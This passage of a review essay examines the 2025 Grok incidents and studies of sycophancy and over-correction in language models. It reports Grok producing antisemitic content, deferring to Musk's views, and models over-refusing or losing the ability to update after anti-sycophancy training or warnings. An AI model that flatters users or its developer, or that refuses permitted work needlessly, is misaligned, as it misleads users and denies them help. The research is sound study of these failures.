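xAI's explanation is essentially one of sycophancy. The instruction to match a post's tone, it said, made Grok give priority to earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, and repeat any leanings that users had already introduced. Musk had said much the same on July 9. Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", he wrote, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), and he later spoke of "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports. If they are right, Grok rejected the consensus because it was agreeing with its users. The deprecated lines told it whom it could offend and whose tone to adopt, which in a thread full of neo-Nazis is a recipe for antisemitism.

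The timing supports this explanation. The published lines were in effect for about 31 hours before the deprecated ones were added. Reports on that period describe partisan answers and the exchange about Hollywood, but not praise for Hitler. Zvi also notes that the private version of Grok, which people use in its own tab and not in public threads, reportedly behaved normally throughout. After xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, it remained in the prompt of Grok 4, a newer model released on July 9. That permission alone does not seem to have been enough to cause the praise for Hitler.

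Mirroring doesn't explain everything. The exchange about Hollywood came before the deprecated instructions went live. On July 8, Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget, and it seems to have brought up the surname itself in the thread about the floods. xAI's statement included no figures on how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the tone instruction caused most of those replies or whether the lines were harmful only in combination.

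Some researchers suspected a change in training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University said a new training approach was a likelier cause than the deleted line. If one line in a system prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was like attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. He thought Musk's point about manipulation had some validity but did not fully explain the posts. Zvi was confident that adding the published line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing comparable, and his baseline assumption was that fine-tuning was responsible. Both commented before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, which weakens their case against a prompt as the cause. Their reasoning still raises the question of why Grok was so easily pushed into this behaviour.

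Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave NPR a simpler explanation, that language models learn from unfiltered internet text and predict the next word without precisely understanding their system prompts. On that view, a condition such as "well substantiated" may restrain a model much less than the prompt's author expects, while the words "politically incorrect" still lead it to produce the kind of text in which they usually appear.

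AI researcher Andreas Schou made a stronger version of this argument to Cooper (2025), a journalist at The American Prospect. He argued that developers train chatbots to be kind, truthful and unprejudiced, qualities that are closely associated in ordinary language. Training a model to be "anti-woke" therefore works against all of them, producing racism, cruelty and Nazism along with the intended politics. This argument applies persona inference to training as well as to prompts. It has the advantage of explaining why the collapse was so broad, since Grok also wrote violent rape fantasies about a Minnesota politician, which no known instruction about the media or political correctness called for. Zvi adds that such a collapse would reinforce itself, because once Grok has written something extreme in a thread, the most likely continuation is whatever someone who wrote such a post would write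 next.

A single hateful persona explains the rest of Grok's behaviour less well. During the same days, Grok kept telling users that Donald Trump had gutted the National Weather Service and that people had died as a result. It also condemned "genocidal" solutions when a user who appeared to be Jewish asked. These answers suggest that the persona varied with the thread, which fits xAI's account. Schou's account is compatible with xAI's, since a weakened Assistant character would presumably adopt the character of the people around it more readily.

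The frequency of these replies is unknown. Users could try as many times as they liked and shared the most outrageous results, and xAI deleted many of the replies. Zvi warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so even a genuine screenshot may leave out part of what the model was responding to. The posts prove that Grok could produce such replies in July 2025, but they can't show how often neutral users received them. That rate is needed to tell whether Grok was mirroring users or its default answers had changed.

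### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 showed a different problem within two days of its release. When users asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only", it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. It did the same for questions about abortion and US immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources from all sides.

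Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" it was made by xAI and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's view whenever someone asked for its own. When the question was whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and made tables of arguments for and against. xAI confirmed the general idea on July 15. The company said that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

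This is sycophancy towards the developer, even though xAI was publicly asking for independence. Distrust of the media did not prevent it and may have made it worse, since a model that discounts the press has to base its answers on another authority. Willison (2025) records the line xAI added to the prompt in response, which said that responses must stem from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Two days earlier, xAI had written in a prompt comment that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, so it evidently didn't think the prompt was the whole problem.

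Musk's views may have played a part in the July 8 posts too. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read points to a reply from that week in which Grok answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Walls took this as a sign that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. If Walls is right, the public bot and the private Grok were running on different models, and comparing them no longer shows that the instructions caused the posts. Read also suggests that Grok became antisemitic by imitating Musk, but this depends on Read's contested judgement of Musk's opinions.

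Live search caused a smaller fault the same week. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its surname. Each post mocking the bot's earlier outburst had added to the apparent evidence that this was its name. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources on its identity, behaviour or preferences. Grok still deferred to Musk after these fixes, and later in the year it called him "the single greatest person in modern history" and said it would draft him ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk again blamed manipulation by users.

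### The New York Times test of Grok's prompts

The New York Times article "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" came closest to a controlled experiment on the published prompts. The reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the programming interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. This method excludes hostile threads and selected screenshots, and it lets readers compare Grok's answers to the same questions under different prompts.

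By July 11, the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions (at least 21), especially those about government and the economy. About a third (about 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, as heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports. On July 8, Grok said that the number of genders was potentially infinite. By July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that there were two.

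A version of Grok for businesses, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", runs without xAI's editorial instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompts therefore caused much of the slant in the public bot. As for Musk's complaint about the foundation model, training had not made Grok noticeably more partisan than its competitors, but it did seem to limit how far a few lines of instructions could move the answers in the direction Musk wanted.

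The simplest form of persona inference does not easily explain these mixed shifts. If "politically incorrect" had evoked a standard right-wing character, the answers on abortion and discrimination should have moved right, as those on taxes did. A libertarian character would fit better, though this is a guess made after the fact. Some of the shifts may also reflect specific complaints from Musk rather than a general effect of scepticism. For example, WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern he often raises.

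Most of the 41 questions concern political opinions, so a shift to the right or left is not a shift towards fringe claims. One of the Times's examples does concern a matter of fact: whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it said that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents, which contradicts the research that Grok itself had cited in June. Grok had moved from declining to endorse a well-supported claim to asserting the opposite. The July prompt required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, and Grok met that requirement by asserting that the data supported its answer.

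## Experiments on making models agree less with users

The Grok incidents do not isolate the effect of making a model resist its users, but researchers have since studied that effect separately. They train or instruct a model to agree less with users, then test how it responds when users are right. In most of these experiments, the model also became less willing to accept true statements or good evidence, although the size of this effect varied greatly and some training avoided it.

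### Pressure without evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-turn test. The model first answers a question with no other context, then receives one of two messages and answers again. The pressure message names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, without giving a reason. The evidence message is a short reference note that supports the right answer. For instance, when a model attributed a violin concerto by Max Bruch to Tchaikovsky, the note was an encyclopaedia sentence about Bruch's concerto.

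Unsupported yielding means giving up a right answer under pressure alone. Rational updating means replacing a wrong answer with the right one after seeing evidence. Their rates are

- R_UY = right answers that become wrong after pressure ÷ all answers that were right at first
- R_RU = wrong answers that become right after evidence ÷ all answers that were wrong at first

A good model has a low R_UY and a high R_RU. Ma and colleagues measured updating twice, presenting the same note once as a reference and once as the user's own opinion.

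The researchers tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Before any further training, three of the models gave up between 50% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, while Alibaba's Qwen3 gave up only 17%. All four corrected more than half of their mistakes when the note appeared as a reference (54% to 64%), but fewer when the user presented it as an opinion (40% to 56%). So the models were discounting good evidence from users even before they were trained to resist.

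### What training against pressure costs

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned each model in three ways, using examples that taught it to keep a right answer under pressure, to correct a wrong answer when given evidence, or to do both. The table shows, in percentage points, how two of these methods changed the results for Llama-3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Under "updating", the first figure is for the note presented as a reference, and the second is for the same note presented as the user's opinion.

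| Questions | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: updating | Both aims: yielding | Both aims: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (little-known people and works) | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
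| AQuA (mathematical word problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

The worst result was on EX-FEVER, where training Llama only to resist pressure cut yielding by 32.9 points but cut updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Before this training, on the separate questions that supplied the training examples, Llama corrected 80% of its mistakes after the reference note and 56% after the user's version. If its rates on the test questions were similar, training reduced them to about 26% and 8%.

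Some of the updating that Llama lost may not have been rational. On a true-or-false question, a model that switches its answer whenever someone replies will correct every mistake and give up every right answer. Llama came close to this on EX-FEVER, where it originally yielded 91% of the time. Training that only stopped the switching would have lowered both yielding and updating, even if the notes had never influenced the model. On PopQA, where Llama had to name the answer itself and could not become right just by switching, yielding fell sharply and updating improved. Switching can't explain all of the lost updating, though, because updating also fell on the word problems, which offered five options.

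Combining the two aims in training removed most of the damage on EX-FEVER, where Llama yielded less and learned slightly more from evidence, but it made Llama yield more often on the word problems. Across the four models and four datasets, combined training improved one measure while worsening another in 7 of 16 cases.

Training for resistance alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 it also made updating worse on at least one of the two measures. The 9 cases varied widely in severity, and include both declines as small as 1.2 points and the collapse on EX-FEVER.

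The remaining four cases all involve Qwen3, which yielded more on every dataset after being trained to resist, by between 4.5 and 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues consider Qwen3 the hardest case because it yielded so little before the training. The training method also mattered. They had used pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. When they trained Qwen3 on the preferred answers alone, it yielded less on three of the four datasets, by at most 7 points.

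### True corrections without a reason

The notes in Ma and colleagues' test always support the right answer. Real users often say something true without giving a reason, and it is less obvious how a model should respond then. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 cases in which older, small models had answered a question wrongly. They asked the question again, adding the right answer as the user's hesitant opinion ("I think the answer is [right answer] ... I am not sure").

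After fine-tuning on examples that promoted disagreement with false claims, the three models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these valid corrections. Without that training, but when asked to think step by step, the models accepted 60.9% to 75.2%. Beigi and colleagues give no figures for the models with neither the training nor the request, so it is unclear exactly how much the training lowered acceptance.

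The step-by-step models accepted more corrections, but this was no sign of better judgement. When a question contained the user's mistake, they answered truthfully less than 10% of the time, compared with 20% to 24% for the models trained to disagree. Training models to disagree had made them reject more of what users said, whether it was true or false. A stricter threshold for accepting users' claims would produce this result even if the models were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

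Beigi and colleagues developed a method that did better on both counts. It rewards a model for its final answer and for each reasoning step that makes the correct answer more certain. The resulting models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of the valid corrections and answered truthfully 43% to 50% of the time when the user was mistaken. A hesitant remark gives a model little reason to change its answer, but it can prompt the model to work through the question again. Reasoning that improves accuracy then helps whether the remark is true or false.

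### Prompts against sycophancy

The developers described earlier often used instructions rather than training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) wrote two system prompts to test this approach in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In the "reflective" prompt, they ask the model to avoid being "overly agreeable", to consider whether a user's claim is correct and to point out problems gently. In the "assertive" prompt, they ask for "useful disagreement over user approval" and tell the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer "merely because the user pushes back".

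The gentler, reflective prompt worked better on Llama-3.1. When a user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one, Llama gave in 57.4% of the time with no system prompt, 43.2% with the assertive prompt and 21.8% with the reflective one. Both prompts had less effect on Qwen2.5, an older relative of Qwen3, which gave in 51.3% of the time with no system prompt, 43.6% with the assertive prompt and 48.3% with the reflective one.

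Both prompts largely failed when the user gave an argument, even one as weak as claiming that the question's wording ruled out the other options. Llama deferred to such arguments 89.7% of the time without a prompt, 89.5% with the assertive prompt and 79.2% with the reflective one. The prompts had reduced Llama's deference to opinions stated without an argument, but had not made it much better at rejecting bad arguments.

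The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's scores on questions that contained no user opinion. Its score fell from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 62.4% to 37.2% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The assertive prompt lowered the scores less, to 54.6% and 53.6%. Llama probably still had the knowledge, because its score on a harder version of MMLU did not fall under either prompt. The instructions may instead have changed how it worded its answers or how readily it committed to one.

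Shapira and colleagues tested both prompts on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Although the prompts mention only the user, they made the models less likely to adopt answers both from the user and from sources described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

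The same pattern appears between models with no added prompt. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion was attributed to a reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so a model that adopted only the correct ones would adopt 50%. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong answers attributed to reliable sources. Opus 5 avoided that error, but according to Shapira and colleagues it was also less willing to change its answer when the source was right.

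One explanation is that models treat a user's opinion as information and give it too much weight. Several experiments support this. Models followed a sentence backing a wrong answer more often when it seemed to come from an expert or reference work than when it came from the user, and they followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. If the model were simply trying to please the user, this should have made it agree less. If the explanation is right, telling a model to care less about approval does not address the main cause, and the model may respond by giving less weight to everything in the conversation.

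### When "uncertain" is an option

A model can also avoid agreeing with a user by answering that it is uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Some prompts included a user's true or false belief, and some also included this instruction (translated): "Unless the proposition is factually true, do not accommodate the user's view."

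When users held false beliefs, the instruction helped in some settings. Of the questions a model had answered correctly before the user stated a belief, the share on which it adopted the user's error fell by up to 6.5 points. But the share on which it switched from correct to uncertain rose by up to 9.4 points for DeepSeek and Doubao. When users held true beliefs, the instruction reduced the number of correct answers in all six settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting uncertain answers as not correct.

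| Model | No belief stated | False belief | False belief, with instruction | True belief | True belief, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 61.3 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 56.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| Doubao | 44.3 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
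| Doubao, reasoning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

An instruction against sycophancy can lower a model's score with users who are right without making it over-correct. A model that ignored unsupported beliefs altogether would do equally well whether the user was right or wrong, and Qwen with reasoning came close to this. Without the instruction, it scored 15 points higher when the user was right than when the user was wrong, and the instruction reduced this difference to 1 point. Both scores ended slightly above its 61.3% score when the user stated no belief, so it had lost only the benefit of a correct hint.

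When Doubao answered without reasoning, the instruction lowered its scores with both kinds of user below the 44.3% it had reached with no stated belief, and about half of its answers were "uncertain". It also gave fewer wrong answers, so it had mainly become more reluctant to commit to an answer. Doubao with reasoning became less accurate with both kinds of user, but their beliefs influenced it as much as before.

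The instruction may not be the only cause of this reluctance. The prompts that contained it also defined the three possible answers and told the model to choose "uncertain" when it lacked confidence or reliable information. The other prompts had no such definitions. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to test the definitions without the instruction about users.

### Whether models use the same parts for both

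How hard it is to avoid over-correction depends partly on whether the same internal parts of a model respond to pressure and to evidence. If they do, a change that weakens one response will tend to weaken the other.

Ma and colleagues looked for these parts in the four models they had tested. They ranked neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, by how much each one moved the model between the right and wrong answer after a message. They made one ranking for messages that applied pressure and one for messages that gave evidence, then compared the top 50 neurons in each. Depending on the model and dataset, the two lists shared 38% to 90% of their neurons, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance.

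They also calculated the average change in a model's internal activity after each kind of message. Each change can be treated as a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine between the pressure and evidence directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and dataset.

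These figures probably overstate how much the two behaviours share. Both measurements compare conversations with and without a second message, so part of the similarity may come from adding any second message, whatever it says. A neutral second message would have been a better control.

Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they altered the models and observed what changed. They picked 1,000 of Llama-3.1's billions of weights, using only examples in which it gave in to users, and set them to zero. This reduced how often Llama gave in to users' unsupported claims from 57.4% to 37.5%, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. But reliable sources also influenced it less. When such a source supplied the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the source moved Llama towards that answer less than half as far as before, measured in log-odds. The effect of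 a user's wrong suggestion fell by only about a third.

In Qwen2.5, the same procedure was more selective, reducing the effect of users' wrong suggestions by about 42% and that of reliable corrections by about 25%. The researchers then selected weights again, using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. Between 30% and 39% of these weights were the same as before, compared with about 1% when they selected weights for plain factual recall.

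Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, appear to contradict these findings. They distinguish sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (repeating a true one). In the early layers of a large Qwen3 model, the directions for the two were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to the model's activity changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest side effect on genuine agreement or praise averaged about 1 point. The researchers found a similar separation in Llama-3.1, one of the models in which both other teams had found shared parts.

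Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish genuine agreement from rational updating. In their main experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could already answer, such as 18 − 12. To agree with a user that the answer is 6, the model only has to compare the claim with its own answer, without learning anything from the user. This comparison doesn't help when the model is wrong, because a true correction contradicts its answer just as a false claim would. The model can tell them apart only by weighing the evidence or working through the question again. The experiments that found the shared parts studied this kind of revision.

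The methods also favour different conclusions. Ma and colleagues' comparison keeps whatever the responses to pressure and evidence have in common, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast one behaviour with the others, which tends to remove what the behaviours share. A single model can have both shared and distinct structure. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used prompts to make a model agree out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. They could tell the three apart perfectly from the model's internal activity, but all three shared one dominant direction in that activity.

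The remaining disagreement is practical and concerns how precisely developers can intervene. Vennemeyer and colleagues give good reason to think that a developer can stop a model from agreeing to things it knows are false without making it deny things it knows are true. It is harder to preserve the model's ability to learn from a correction. Ma and colleagues removed the shared part of their pressure and evidence directions before using them to adjust the models. They counted an adjustment as successful if the model updated more on evidence without yielding more to pressure. Successes rose from 5 to 10 out of 36 on a single dataset.

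Praise is easier to separate from agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praise was nearly unrelated to those for both kinds of agreement in almost every layer. They could also increase or reduce praise with much smaller effects on agreement. An instruction against flattery, like the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT, might therefore make a model's tone less gushing without changing how often it accepts a false claim.

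### Users who doubt the scientific consensus

Most of the questions in these experiments are about topics such as composers, arithmetic or web searches, where resisting the user has no particular connection with accepting or rejecting a scientific consensus. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested a case where the two are connected, by having three small open models answer questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon did not train or instruct the models to resist, so the results show their default behaviour.

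Llama-3.1 stated the consensus on climate change more firmly to sceptics. The rate of wording that asserted the consensus rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strong sceptics, while users who merely sounded concerned had almost no effect. A judge comparing pairs of answers to the same question rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Llama's position hardly changed, as its answers were already near the top of a coarser scale of fidelity to the consensus with every kind of user.

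A model that opposes its user can therefore become more orthodox, but developers cannot count on this. Qwen2.5 shifted in the same direction as Llama but less, and Mistral hardly shifted at all. Mistral's internal activity did not clearly distinguish sceptical from neutral users, which suggests that this was because it barely detected the users' scepticism.

Llama's reaction also depended on the topic and the length of the conversation. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. In five-turn conversations about climate change, in which the user grew more sceptical and ended with openly conspiratorial remarks, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but stated the established facts less firmly. This five-turn test used few questions, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

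None of these experiments tests whether making a model resist users also makes it offer conspiracy theories to neutral users. They give good evidence of over-correction, especially when the training or prompt encourages only resistance, but the over-correcting models keep a wrong answer or say they are uncertain. The nearest case is a set of misconceptions used by Vennemeyer and colleagues, in which one user suggests that a secret military base lies beneath Denver Airport. Their model agreed with users' misinformation in about half of its answers to this set, but the fringe claim came from the user.

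## Experiments on telling models to distrust sources or take an outsider's view

Searches of recent preprints found no study that told several models to distrust the consensus or to be politically incorrect, then scored how often they endorsed fringe claims to neutral users. That would be the most direct test of whether instructed doubt leads to fringe belief. The New York Times came closest when it replayed Grok's prompts, but it tested one company's chatbot and asked mostly about political opinions. Researchers have tested related prompts that warn models about false messages, tell them that the user distrusts the media, or assign them a political identity. Warnings and general scepticism mostly made models stricter. Agreement with conspiracy theories rose most clearly when prompts asked the model to speak for someone likely to believe them.

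### Warnings and general scepticism

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a warning makes a model more discerning or only stricter. Three open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) rated the credibility of 250 genuine and 250 machine-generated items from 1 to 7. The genuine items restated guidance from public agencies. For the generated items, the researchers told language models to write misleading stories about elections, health, finance, education and public services.

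The models rated the items again after reading different messages, such as a bare warning about misleading claims, a general instruction to be sceptical or a piece of unrelated text. The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen genuine item higher than a randomly chosen generated one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lowering every rating by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged, so it can distinguish better judgement from a general loss of trust. The threshold, c, follows the same sign convention as in the theory described earlier, so a positive change means a more sceptical model.

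The table gives the AUC after each message, followed by the change in c.

| Message | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Unrelated text | 0.679 / +0.14 | 0.671 / +0.28 | 0.710 / +0.37 |
| Bare warning | 0.816 / +0.09 | 0.713 / +0.14 | 0.750 / +0.35 |
| General scepticism | 0.789 / 0.00 | 0.672 / −0.04 | 0.821 / +1.36 |
| Warning with fact-checked false claims | 0.827 / −0.02 | 0.675 / −0.28 | 0.707 / +0.04 |
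| Warning with generated examples | 0.683 / +0.12 | 0.674 / +0.31 | 0.759 / +0.38 |

On Llama and GPT-OSS, most of the messages changed the threshold much more than they changed discrimination. The warning's content may not have mattered much, since unrelated text made GPT-OSS about as strict as the bare warning did. On Gemma, however, the bare warning improved discrimination and barely changed the threshold, while a warning with generated examples made discrimination worse.

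Of these messages, the general instruction to be sceptical is the closest to what developers write. It had almost no effect on Llama, helped Gemma a little, and made GPT-OSS much stricter but also more discerning, raising its AUC by 0.094. We can compare GPT-OSS's two changes on one scale by assuming the bell curves described earlier, for which d′ = √2 × z(AUC). Discernment (d′) then rose by about 0.45, from 0.85 to 1.30, while strictness (c) rose by 1.36.

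GPT-OSS lowered its average rating of the generated items from 5.80 to 4.45, and of the genuine items from 6.43 to 5.82. Its trust in official guidance fell less than its trust in the other material, whereas a conspiratorial character would presumably have lost more trust in official guidance. A plain request for scepticism therefore does not seem to have brought out such a character, at least in this model.

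The higher AUC does not show that GPT-OSS got better at spotting falsehoods. Two annotators checked 150 of the generated items and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The models that wrote the items had mostly produced plausible announcements, despite their instructions. In a separate analysis, Kanaan and colleagues found that text written to mislead relied on vague phrases such as "some experts" and "local officials", so GPT-OSS may have marked items down for vagueness instead.

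### What the warning did to actions

Kanaan and colleagues also tested whether a warning changes what models do. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice, and then a user asked them to act on it. The models had simulated tools for submitting a form, sending a payment, sharing a message or adding a calendar event. Before some trials, they read a 44-word warning that fraud often involves urgent deadlines, account checks and fee payments. The table shows the percentage of notices each model acted on.

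| Model | False notices | False notices, after warning | Legitimate notices | Legitimate notices, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 83 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

With the warning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its legitimate actions also fell, from 89% to 48%. If acting on a notice counts as accepting it, then by the formulas given earlier, Gemini's d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, while c rose from −0.3 to 0.8. The warning made Gemini far more reluctant to act and, if anything, slightly worse at choosing when to act. Llama's d′ also fell, from about 1.1 to 0.7.

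Gemini had little room to improve because it refused every false request for a payment or login details even without the warning. All of its improvement therefore came from notices about schedules, locations and procedures, and the models couldn't check whether those were true. A model that can't investigate a claim can respond to a warning only by trusting less. A chatbot with a working search tool might do better.

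After the warning, all five models' ratings separated false notices from legitimate ones better. But models often ignored their own ratings. Without a warning, they acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower out of 7. Asking for the rating also reduced harmful actions, which rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the researchers left the question out. A test that asks a model whether it believes a claim may therefore make the model look more careful than it would be without the question.

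The warning told the models to verify claims "through an independent official channel", whereas an instruction to distrust the authorities, like xAI's, would lead them to discount that kind of source.

### Refusals across 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern in a different behaviour, refusing unsafe requests. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, including answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification and answering only when the evidence supports it. Some versions of each prompt were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some added a default for doubtful cases. They tested ten open models on 850 requests, some harmful and others that only sounded harmful. Because of the cost, they tested three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5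 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on only 28 to 30 requests each.

In this study, d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures how reluctant the model is to refuse. A more cautious model refuses more and so has a lower c. Kanaan and colleagues use the opposite convention.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the effects using partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. The priority in the system prompt explained 28.6% of this variation in the threshold for refusing and 8.0% in discrimination. More detailed prompts also lowered the threshold but had no reliable effect on discrimination. Differences between models were much larger than either effect.

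The average c fell from 0.553 under prompts to answer directly to 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and c fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

Of the eight priorities, the demand for evidence sounds most like an instruction to think critically. Prompts with this priority produced an average d′ of 2.25, compared with 2.46 for prompts to answer directly. The gap was small and varied between models, but it is a reason not to assume that asking for evidence makes a model more discerning.

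These results concern refusals, and a model can refuse to explain how to build a weapon without doubting any fact about it. The labels are also rough, since a small language model sorted the responses into six categories, and a human rater who checked 105 responses from the commercial models agreed with 69% of its final labels. The study does show, on many more models than Kanaan and colleagues tested, that a prompt can easily change how often a model does something without making it much better at judging when to do it.

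### A user who distrusts the media

The closest experiment on distrust of the media, rather than general scepticism, put that distrust in the model's memory of the user. Many chatbots store facts about their users and insert them into later conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how such memories affect the sources AI agents cite when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections.

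Hagar gave three OpenAI and three Anthropic models the same five questions, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role in deciding the election. For each question, a simulated search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim, for instance by attributing views about the September 11 attacks to a Senate candidate who did not hold them. Each model answered each question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

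One memory began "User does not trust the mainstream media" and then described the user as developing a theory about possible problems with the integrity of the election. This memory raised the share of answers citing the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 percentage points compared with no memory, averaged over the six models (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.0).

| Model | No memory | Memory of media distrust |
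|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

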